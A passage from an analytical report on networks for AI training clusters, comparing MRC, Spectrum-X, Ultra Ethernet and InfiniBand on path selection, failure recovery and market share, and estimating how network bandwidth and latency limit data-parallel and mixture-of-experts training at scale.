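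1. The sender picks a set of paths, typically 128 to 256, divided equally among the planes, and uses a different one for each packet.
2. If a switch marks a packet because its queue is growing, the receiver reports this and the sender avoids that path for a while.
3. If a packet disappears without a trimmed header arriving, the sender assumes the path has failed. It stops using the path and resends the packet on another.
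4. The sender tests abandoned paths in the background and returns to those that work again.

MRC turns PFC off because a sprayed transfer reaches its last switch over hundreds of paths, and a pause could block many of them. In OpenAI's clusters, the sender also fixes the whole route, using SRv6 to write the list of switches into the packet's address. Araujo and colleagues disabled route calculation on the switches because two systems rerouting traffic at the same time would interfere with each other.

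| Network | How packets get their path | When a buffer fills |
|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand with adaptive routing | Switches avoid busy links | Sender waits for credits |
| Ordinary RoCE | Switches hash each flow to one path | PFC pauses the neighbour |
| Spectrum-X | NIC picks the plane, switches pick the link, for every packet | PFC pauses the neighbour |
| Ultra Ethernet | Sender varies a number that switches hash, for every packet | Switch can trim the packet; credits are optional |
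| MRC in OpenAI's clusters | Sender fixes the full route, for every packet | Switch can trim the packet; no PFC |

### How much bandwidth the new designs deliver

The best evidence on Spectrum-X and MRC comes from the companies that built them. Khashab and colleagues work at NVIDIA, while Araujo and colleagues work at OpenAI, Microsoft and the chip companies that implemented MRC. Both groups use ordinary RoCE as their baseline, so their results show how much Ethernet has improved but not whether it has caught up with InfiniBand.

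Khashab and colleagues tested 64 nodes of a cluster with 1,024 H100 GPUs and 400 Gb/s NICs, choosing pairs of GPUs so that all traffic crossed the upper tiers of the network. With Spectrum-X, 99% of pairs got at least 377 Gb/s. With ordinary RoCE, the median was 300 Gb/s, and some pairs got only 25 Gb/s. The paper gives the Spectrum-X result as 98% of the theoretical line rate, although 377 Gb/s is 94% of 400 Gb/s, presumably because the theoretical rate excludes packet headers.

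Competing traffic made the gap between Spectrum-X and ordinary RoCE much larger in a DeepSeek-V3 training test on 16 nodes. Without that traffic, a training step took 667 milliseconds with Spectrum-X and 735 with ordinary RoCE. When 16 other nodes flooded the network, a step took 668 milliseconds with Spectrum-X and 1,180 with ordinary RoCE.

Araujo and colleagues measured MRC at 770 of 800 Gb/s between two machines, but their larger test is stronger evidence. In it, 42,000 GPUs exchanged data with neighbouring peers at the same time, and each NIC carried up to 92 GB/s (736 Gb/s), or 92% of nominal. This traffic pattern is still fairly easy, since each node has just one partner and neighbours may share a leaf switch, so an all-to-all at that scale would be a harder test.

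The two groups disagree about whether the sender should choose the path. Khashab and colleagues compared Spectrum-X with a scheme in which the sender sets one number that determines both the plane and the route, as in MRC. With four all-to-alls running on 32 nodes, Spectrum-X reached about 92 GB/s, while the alternative fluctuated between 55 and 80 GB/s. They attribute the difference to the alternative mixing congestion control with path selection. However, they don't identify the alternative as MRC, and the result may depend on how well NVIDIA implemented a design it was arguing against. Araujo and colleagues' case against PFC has a similar gap, because they tested PFC in ordinary RoCE and not in Spectrum-X.

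### Recovery from failures

A large cluster has so many links that some are always failing. Khashab and colleagues cut one of a NIC's four links in a cluster with 1,152 GPUs. Traffic between the NIC's node and another node stopped, then returned to 75% of its original rate, the most that three links can carry. Recovery took under 3 milliseconds, compared with 1.08 seconds for a software method.

In their simulation of a 256,000-GPU cluster, link failures lengthened the slowest 1% of collectives by about 20% if NICs recovered within 10 milliseconds, and by 260% if recovery took 300 milliseconds.

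MRC avoids a failed path between switches within tens of microseconds. When a NIC's own link fails, the NIC has to move many connections to other planes, which Araujo and colleagues say typically takes a few seconds in their clusters. NVIDIA measured a much shorter 3 milliseconds, but for a single transfer between two nodes.

The paper also reports failures during real training runs. In a job with 50,000 GPUs, a faulty transceiver on a leaf switch repeatedly interrupted the links to four nodes, three of which were part of the job. Throughput fell by about 25% for a minute and then returned to normal, and no node had to leave the job. In a job with 75,000 GPUs, a second-tier switch stopped forwarding packets. Throughput dipped until the NICs found other paths, and rebooting the switch later had no visible effect.

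MRC can't compensate for every fault. In a test with 64 GPUs, randomly dropping 0.1% of packets had little effect on large sums, but at 1% loss, MRC delivered only about a third of the intended throughput and RoCE was practically unusable.

### Comparisons with InfiniBand

In its best-known performance figure for Spectrum-X, NVIDIA claims "up to 1.6x higher AI networking performance than off-the-shelf Ethernet". It also claims up to 95% network efficiency with more than 100,000 GPUs. Neither figure compares Spectrum-X with InfiniBand. If both applied to the same network, ordinary Ethernet would be about 59% efficient, which is plausible for untuned RoCE.

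Meta made a more direct comparison with two 24,000-GPU clusters that it announced in 2024. Both have the same port speed, but one uses RoCE and the other uses InfiniBand. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on the RoCE cluster and smaller Llama 3 models on the InfiniBand cluster. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta tuned both clusters to give equivalent performance on these large jobs. For the RoCE cluster, it split the traffic between two GPUs into 16 flows, improved the hash, and used upper-tier switches with large buffers.

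This is good evidence that a skilled operator could close the gap at 400 Gb/s, even before the new protocols. But Meta didn't publish side-by-side measurements, so a difference of a few percent could have gone unreported. *The New AI Networks*, by SemiAnalysis, is consistent with Meta's experience. It describes standard Ethernet as "still far behind in performance" unless a company puts significant work into its own implementation.

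MLPerf, the main public benchmark of training speed, doesn't settle the question either, because it times whole systems, which usually differ in software, number of GPUs or other hardware as well as in their networks. Testing may improve, at least for Ethernet. The IETF's *AI Fabric Bench* (2026), a draft from July, sets out vendor-independent tests for RoCE and Ultra Ethernet.

For large training jobs, well-engineered Ethernet probably delivers about as much bandwidth as InfiniBand. InfiniBand still has an advantage for short messages and for sums that can use SHARP, but the published tests don't show how large that advantage is at 800 Gb/s.

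### Market shares and dependence on NVIDIA

Buyers have moved quickly to Ethernet. InfiniBand had more than 80% of the market for AI cluster networks in late 2023, according to data from the research firm Dell'Oro in ISE Magazine's *Ethernet is Winning the War Against InfiniBand in AI Back-End Networks* (2025). By 2025 Ethernet made up more than two-thirds of switch sales in AI clusters, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet More Than Doubles Size of InfiniBand as the Leading Fabric* (2026).

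InfiniBand sales also grew, more than tripling in the first quarter of 2026 as 800 Gb/s switches shipped with Blackwell Ultra, according to Communications Today's *AI network ethernet switch sales more than double in Q1 2026*, while Ethernet's share stayed at about two-thirds. Ethernet extended its lead in the second quarter. Dell'Oro Group's *AI Back-End Ethernet Sales More Than Double in 3Q2026* (2026) reports further growth in Ethernet sales, but part of it comes from scale-up networks, so it is no longer a reliable measure of how Ethernet is competing with InfiniBand.

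Price and choice of supplier also affect these shares, so they don't measure performance. TrendForce estimates that InfiniBand hardware costs about three times as much as Ethernet hardware, and Ethernet buyers have more suppliers to choose from. Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks* ranks Celestica first in Ethernet switch sales for AI clusters in the second quarter of 2026, ahead of NVIDIA, Arista and Cisco.

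Choosing Ethernet doesn't necessarily end a buyer's dependence on NVIDIA, because Spectrum-X gets its performance from NVIDIA switches and NICs working together. Gilad Shainer, NVIDIA's head of networking, denies that this makes it a closed system. In an interview for theCUBE Research's *NVIDIA's AI networking moat is real*, he says that Spectrum-X uses standard Ethernet protocols, that its switches and NICs each work with other companies' equipment, and that the switches can run several operating systems. NVIDIA also says customers can run MRC on the same hardware instead of NVIDIA's own protocol.

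Analysts at theCUBE Research accept that Spectrum-X parts can connect to other vendors' equipment but doubt that they will perform as well with it. If replacing a Spectrum-X switch makes collectives much slower, the customer still depends on NVIDIA in practice.

OpenAI's experience with MRC partly reduces that doubt. The cluster that ran the 50,000-GPU job has both NVIDIA and Broadcom switches, so frontier training doesn't require all the switches to come from NVIDIA. But the cluster's NICs were all NVIDIA's, and Araujo and colleagues report results for AMD's and Broadcom's NICs only from testbeds with 64 GPUs or fewer.

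## Has bandwidth kept pace with computing speed, and does it limit training?

Since 2017, network bandwidth per GPU has grown as fast as 16-bit computing speed, but it has fallen far behind the 8-bit and 4-bit speeds of newer GPUs. This gap doesn't necessarily limit training, because engineers can change how much arithmetic a GPU does for each byte it sends by giving it more training data per step or dividing the model differently.

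### Bandwidth per unit of computing speed

Vendors state computing speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). One PFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A chip computes faster at lower precision (fewer bits per number), but the results are less exact. The table divides each GPU's scale-out bandwidth by its peak speed at each precision.

| GPU | Gb/s per GPU | PFLOP/s at 16, 8 and 4 bits | Gb/s per PFLOP/s, 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
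|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 50 | 0.125, –, – | 400 | – | – |
| A100 (2020) | 200 | 0.312, –, – | 640 | – | – |
| H100 (2022) | 400 | 0.989, 1.98, – | 400 | 200 | – |
| GB200 with ConnectX-7 (2024) | 400 | 2.5, 5, 10 | 160 | 80 | 40 |
| GB200 with ConnectX-8 (2024) | 800 | 2.5, 5, 10 | 320 | 160 | 80 |
| GB300 (2025) | 800 | 2.5, 5, 15 | 320 | 160 | 53 |
| Vera Rubin (2026) | 1,600 | 4, 17.5, 35 | 400 | 91 | 46 |

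All speeds in the table are for dense matrices, which training normally uses. Datasheets often give a figure "with sparsity" that is twice as high because it assumes half the numbers are zero. For example, NVIDIA's H100 datasheet lists 1,979 TFLOP/s at 16 bits with sparsity, which is 989 dense. The V100 and A100 speeds come from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024), the GB200 and Rubin speeds from NVIDIA's product pages, and the GB300 speed from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA · Blackwell*. NVIDIA's DGX GB300 page implies 10 PFLOP/s at 8 bits "without sparsity", but that is probably the sparse figure, mislabeled.

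At 16 bits, whether bandwidth has kept pace with computing speed depends on the starting point. Rubin has the same ratio of bandwidth to computing speed as the V100 and the H100, and about 40% less than the A100, which had unusually high bandwidth for its speed. The ratio was lowest for the GB200 with the older NIC. It recovered with Rubin, which has twice the bandwidth of GB300 but only 60% more 16-bit speed. *Vera Rubin NVL72* guesses that most workloads will run 1.5 to 2 times as fast on Rubin as on GB300, depending on whether computation or communication limits them.

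At lower precisions, network bandwidth has fallen behind computing speed. The 8-bit ratio fell by more than half from the H100 to Rubin. At each chip's lowest training precision, the ratio fell from 640 for the A100 to 46 for Rubin, a factor of 14. This overstates the change for most training runs, which mix precisions and don't do all their arithmetic in 4 bits. But the data sent over the network doesn't necessarily shrink when the arithmetic uses fewer bits. If a GPU computes in 4 bits but still sends its gradients in 16, it finishes its arithmetic much sooner and has just as much data to send.

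### Growth rates

From the A100 to Rubin, bandwidth per GPU doubled every two years. Over the same period, 16-bit computing speed rose 13-fold, doubling about every 20 months, and speed at the lowest training precision rose 112-fold, doubling about every 11 months. From the V100 to Rubin, bandwidth and 16-bit speed both grew 32-fold.

Published trends often show a much wider gap, but they measure something different. In *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) estimate that peak server FLOP/s grew 3-fold every two years and interconnect bandwidth 1.4-fold, which over two decades amounts to about 60,000-fold and 30-fold. Their series starts in the late 1990s, long before GPU clusters, and the text doesn't specify which links the interconnect figures cover. The FLOP/s figures also include the move to lower precision, which Gholami and colleagues credit with more than a tenfold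 gain.

*Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by the research group Epoch AI, gave no growth rate for interconnect bandwidth. Its bandwidth data covered only NVLink, PCIe and the direct links between Google's TPUs, so it couldn't have been used to calculate a rate for InfiniBand or Ethernet. The paper's best-known result, that computing speed doubles every 2.3 years, is for 32-bit arithmetic, and 16-bit matrix units were on average about eight times as fast as that.

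### How many tokens a GPU needs

A slow network does not delay training if the GPU has enough arithmetic to do during the transfer. In data parallelism, GPUs can sum the gradients for one layer while computing those for the next. The sum therefore has to fit within the backward pass, the part of a training step that computes gradients. Let F be a GPU's speed in FLOP/s, B its network bandwidth in bytes per second, and N the number of GPUs in its scale-up domain. Every GPU has a full copy of a model with P parameters and processes T tokens per step.

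1. The backward pass takes about four operations per parameter per token, so it lasts 4PT/F seconds.
2. A 16-bit gradient fills 2P bytes. Summing it in a large ring means sending almost twice that, 4P bytes.
3. The GPUs of a scale-up domain first add up their gradients over NVLink. Each then sends only its share of the result through its NIC, which takes 4P/(N × B) seconds.
4. The sum stays hidden if step 3 takes no longer than step 1.

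The model's size cancels out, leaving:

**tokens per GPU ≥ F / (N × B)**

An H100 with no NVLink neighbours would need 989 × 10¹² / (50 × 10⁹), or about 19,800 tokens per step. In a server with eight H100s, each needs about 2,500. *How to Think About GPUs*, a guide from Google, gives the same number, and gives 5,625 for a B200 in the same kind of server with the same 400 Gb/s NICs.

The result is different for racks with 72 GPUs, as the next table shows. Its last column applies the same formula to NVLink, because in pure data parallelism the whole gradient must also pass through it.

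| System | GPUs in domain | Tokens per GPU to hide network traffic | Tokens per GPU to hide NVLink traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 2,500 | 2,200 |
| B200 server, 400 Gb/s | 8 | 5,600 | 2,500 |
| GB200 rack, 400 Gb/s | 72 | 690 | 2,800 |
| GB200 or GB300 rack, 800 Gb/s | 72 | 350 | 2,800 |
| Vera Rubin rack | 72 | 280 | 2,200 |

In the racks, NVLink becomes the tighter limit, even though it is much faster than the NIC. (The Rubin figure assumes 3.6 TB/s of NVLink per GPU. At the 3 TB/s on NVIDIA's product page, the figure would be 2,700.) A larger scale-up domain therefore relieves the scale-out network without faster NICs.

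The formula assumes that the GPU runs at peak speed, that the network delivers its full bandwidth, and that the two overlap perfectly. Real GPUs run below peak, which lowers the threshold. At 40% of peak, roughly what Meta reported for Llama 3, the H100 threshold falls from 2,500 to 1,000 tokens per GPU. Real networks also deliver less than their full bandwidth, especially if the top tier is oversubscribed, and this raises the threshold. Precision matters as much as GPU or network speed. A Rubin rack running at its full 4-bit speed with 16-bit gradients would need 2,400 tokens per GPU, about the same as an H100 server at 16 bits.

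### Why engineers divide the model

Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs with batches (the data processed in one step) of 16 million tokens. That is about 1,000 tokens per GPU, which is below the H100 threshold. Pure data parallelism would have needed a batch of 40 million tokens, and with 100,000 H100s in eight-GPU servers it would need 250 million. Beyond the critical batch size, more data per step hardly improves the gradient, so the extra computation is largely wasted.

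Meta instead spread each copy of the model over 128 GPUs. Sixteen servers formed a pipeline, each handling some of the layers, and the eight GPUs in each server split those layers between them. Each GPU therefore had to sum only 1/128 of the gradient. Replacing N with 128 in the formula lowers the threshold to about 155 tokens per GPU. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) credits the pipeline with making such a small batch per GPU workable.

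Pipelining, however, leaves less of the backward pass to overlap with the gradient sum. The batch passes through in small pieces, and a server can't finish computing its gradient until the last piece has gone through. GPUs may also sit idle while the pipeline fills and empties, unless the software uses a more complicated schedule.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its experts. This saves arithmetic, but the GPUs still have to sum gradients for all the experts. If each token uses k of E experts, the threshold rises by a factor of E/k. *How to Think About GPUs* calculates a threshold of 79,200 tokens per GPU for an open-weight OpenAI model with 128 experts and four active per token, using pure data parallelism on H100 servers.

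Placing the experts on different GPUs solves that problem. DeepSeek-V3 also uses one in 32 of its experts for each token, and DeepSeek trained it with only two copies of the model, each spread over 1,024 GPUs, so little gradient data had to cross the network. Each GPU processed about 30,000 tokens, far more than the few hundred that the formula requires with this arrangement. But every token has to travel to its experts and back in every layer that has them.

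Larger batches don't help with this traffic, because communication and arithmetic both grow in proportion to the number of tokens. The ratio between them depends on the width of an expert, which is the size of its inner layer. If the model represents each token as D numbers of 16 bits and an expert has width W, a round trip moves 4D bytes and the expert does about 4DW operations. In the forward pass, the exchange is therefore hidden only if W is at least F/B, which is again 19,800 for an H100 and is 20,000 for Rubin at 16 bits. DeepSeek-V3's experts are far narrower, and DeepSeek kept each exchange within eight servers.

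The scale-up domain makes a large difference here. DeepSeek's groups of 64 GPUs would fit inside one 72-GPU rack, where the traffic could stay on NVLink. According to SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, when a model serves users from B200 servers, the bandwidth available to each GPU drops from 900 GB/s to 50 GB/s once the experts occupy more than eight GPUs.

### How large can a training run get?

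Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a three-month training run could be before moving data substantially slows the GPUs. They simulated all the ways of dividing a model and looked for the point where utilization falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain.

Their reasoning starts from the usual recipe of training larger models on proportionally more data. Ten times the computation in the same three months takes about ten times as many GPUs, but they expect the batch to grow only slowly. The work in each step therefore gets divided into smaller and smaller pieces. Halving a matrix in every dimension cuts the arithmetic by a factor of eight and the data at its edges by only four, so small pieces need more communication for each operation. These are their results for models without experts:

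| Hardware | Largest efficient run, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| A100 | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| H100 with a tenth of the latency | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| H100 with NVLink speed across the whole cluster | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| H100 with both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ |

The H100 has a lower limit than the A100, even though its computing, memory and network are all faster. In the paper's simplified formula, the limit rises with the fourth power of network bandwidth and the square of memory bandwidth, and falls with the fourth power of computing speed. From the A100 to the H100, network bandwidth doubled and memory bandwidth rose by a factor of about 2.2, but computing speed more than tripled.

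The formula also applies to newer systems if each scale-up domain is treated as one very large GPU, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph did with servers. At 16 bits, eight-GPU B200 servers with 400 Gb/s NICs have a limit of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a fifth of the H100's. GB200 racks with the same NICs reach about 2 × 10²⁹, ten times the H100's. With 800 Gb/s or more per GPU, the racks' bandwidth limit rises to at least 3 × 10³⁰, where latency would already be slowing the run. These are rough upper estimates because they ignore bottlenecks inside the rack. Switching to faster 4-bit arithmetic would lower them steeply unless the data shrank as well.

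Larger batches could raise the limit even more, because it grows with the square of the batch size. The simplified formula uses a batch of 4 million tokens, so Llama 3's 16 million would multiply the limit by 16. DeepSeek-V3 used 63 million, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, and the sparsity offsets much of that gain. *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, Epoch AI's summary of the work, reports that a newer estimate of how batches can grow moves the drop in utilization from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Nobody knows whether batches can keep growing that fast without wasting computation.

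GPUs could also communicate less often. The model assumes that they sum their gradients at every step, so it doesn't cover methods in which groups of GPUs train separately for many steps and then combine their results. Such methods would reduce gradient traffic between groups, but not the exchanges within each copy of the model being trained. They also change the training process, possibly for the worse.

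Current runs are probably still well below the predicted limit. If the 75,000 GPUs of OpenAI's largest reported GB200 job ran for three months at 40% of their 16-bit peak, they would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations. Reaching the limit of 2 × 10²⁸ in the same time would take about 2.5 million such GPUs. So the prediction remains untested, and cost may limit training before bandwidth does. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a 10³⁰ FLOP run would cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

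### What happens when a GPU loses bandwidth

OpenAI reports that the slowdown from network faults varies between training jobs but "tends to be significantly less" than the capacity lost. If communication took up the whole training step, losing one of a NIC's eight ports would slow the entire job by an eighth, because all the GPUs wait for the slowest.

This suggests that much of the communication in OpenAI's jobs overlaps with computation, or that the jobs don't need the full 800 Gb/s most of the time. Bandwidth still matters to these jobs, because they wouldn't slow down at all if they had capacity to spare. OpenAI gives no percentages, so we can't estimate how much faster its training would run with more bandwidth.

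### Latency matters more as bandwidth grows

Khashab and colleagues observe that collectives become "highly sensitive" to latency as bandwidth grows beyond 800 Gb/s. Sending 1 megabyte takes 10 microseconds at 800 Gb/s and 5 at 1.6 Tb/s. If cables, switches and software add another 10 microseconds, the total falls only from 20 to 15, so doubling the bandwidth makes the transfer only a third faster. The evidence is NVIDIA's simulation of an all-to-all among 256 endpoints, in which higher latency considerably slowed messages of the sizes common in training.

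Latency also sets the only hard limit in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model. Buying more GPUs adds bandwidth, even if each GPU then works less efficiently, but it can't shorten steps that must happen one after another. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for each matrix multiplication and the communication that follows it. A neural network with 120 layers needs 480 of these multiplications in sequence, so a training step can't take less than 4.3 milliseconds. Llama 3's steps took about six seconds, judging by its size and speed, which is more than a thousand times that minimum. The margin would be gone for a training run of around 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. According to Epoch AI, latency has improved more slowly since the V100 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance.
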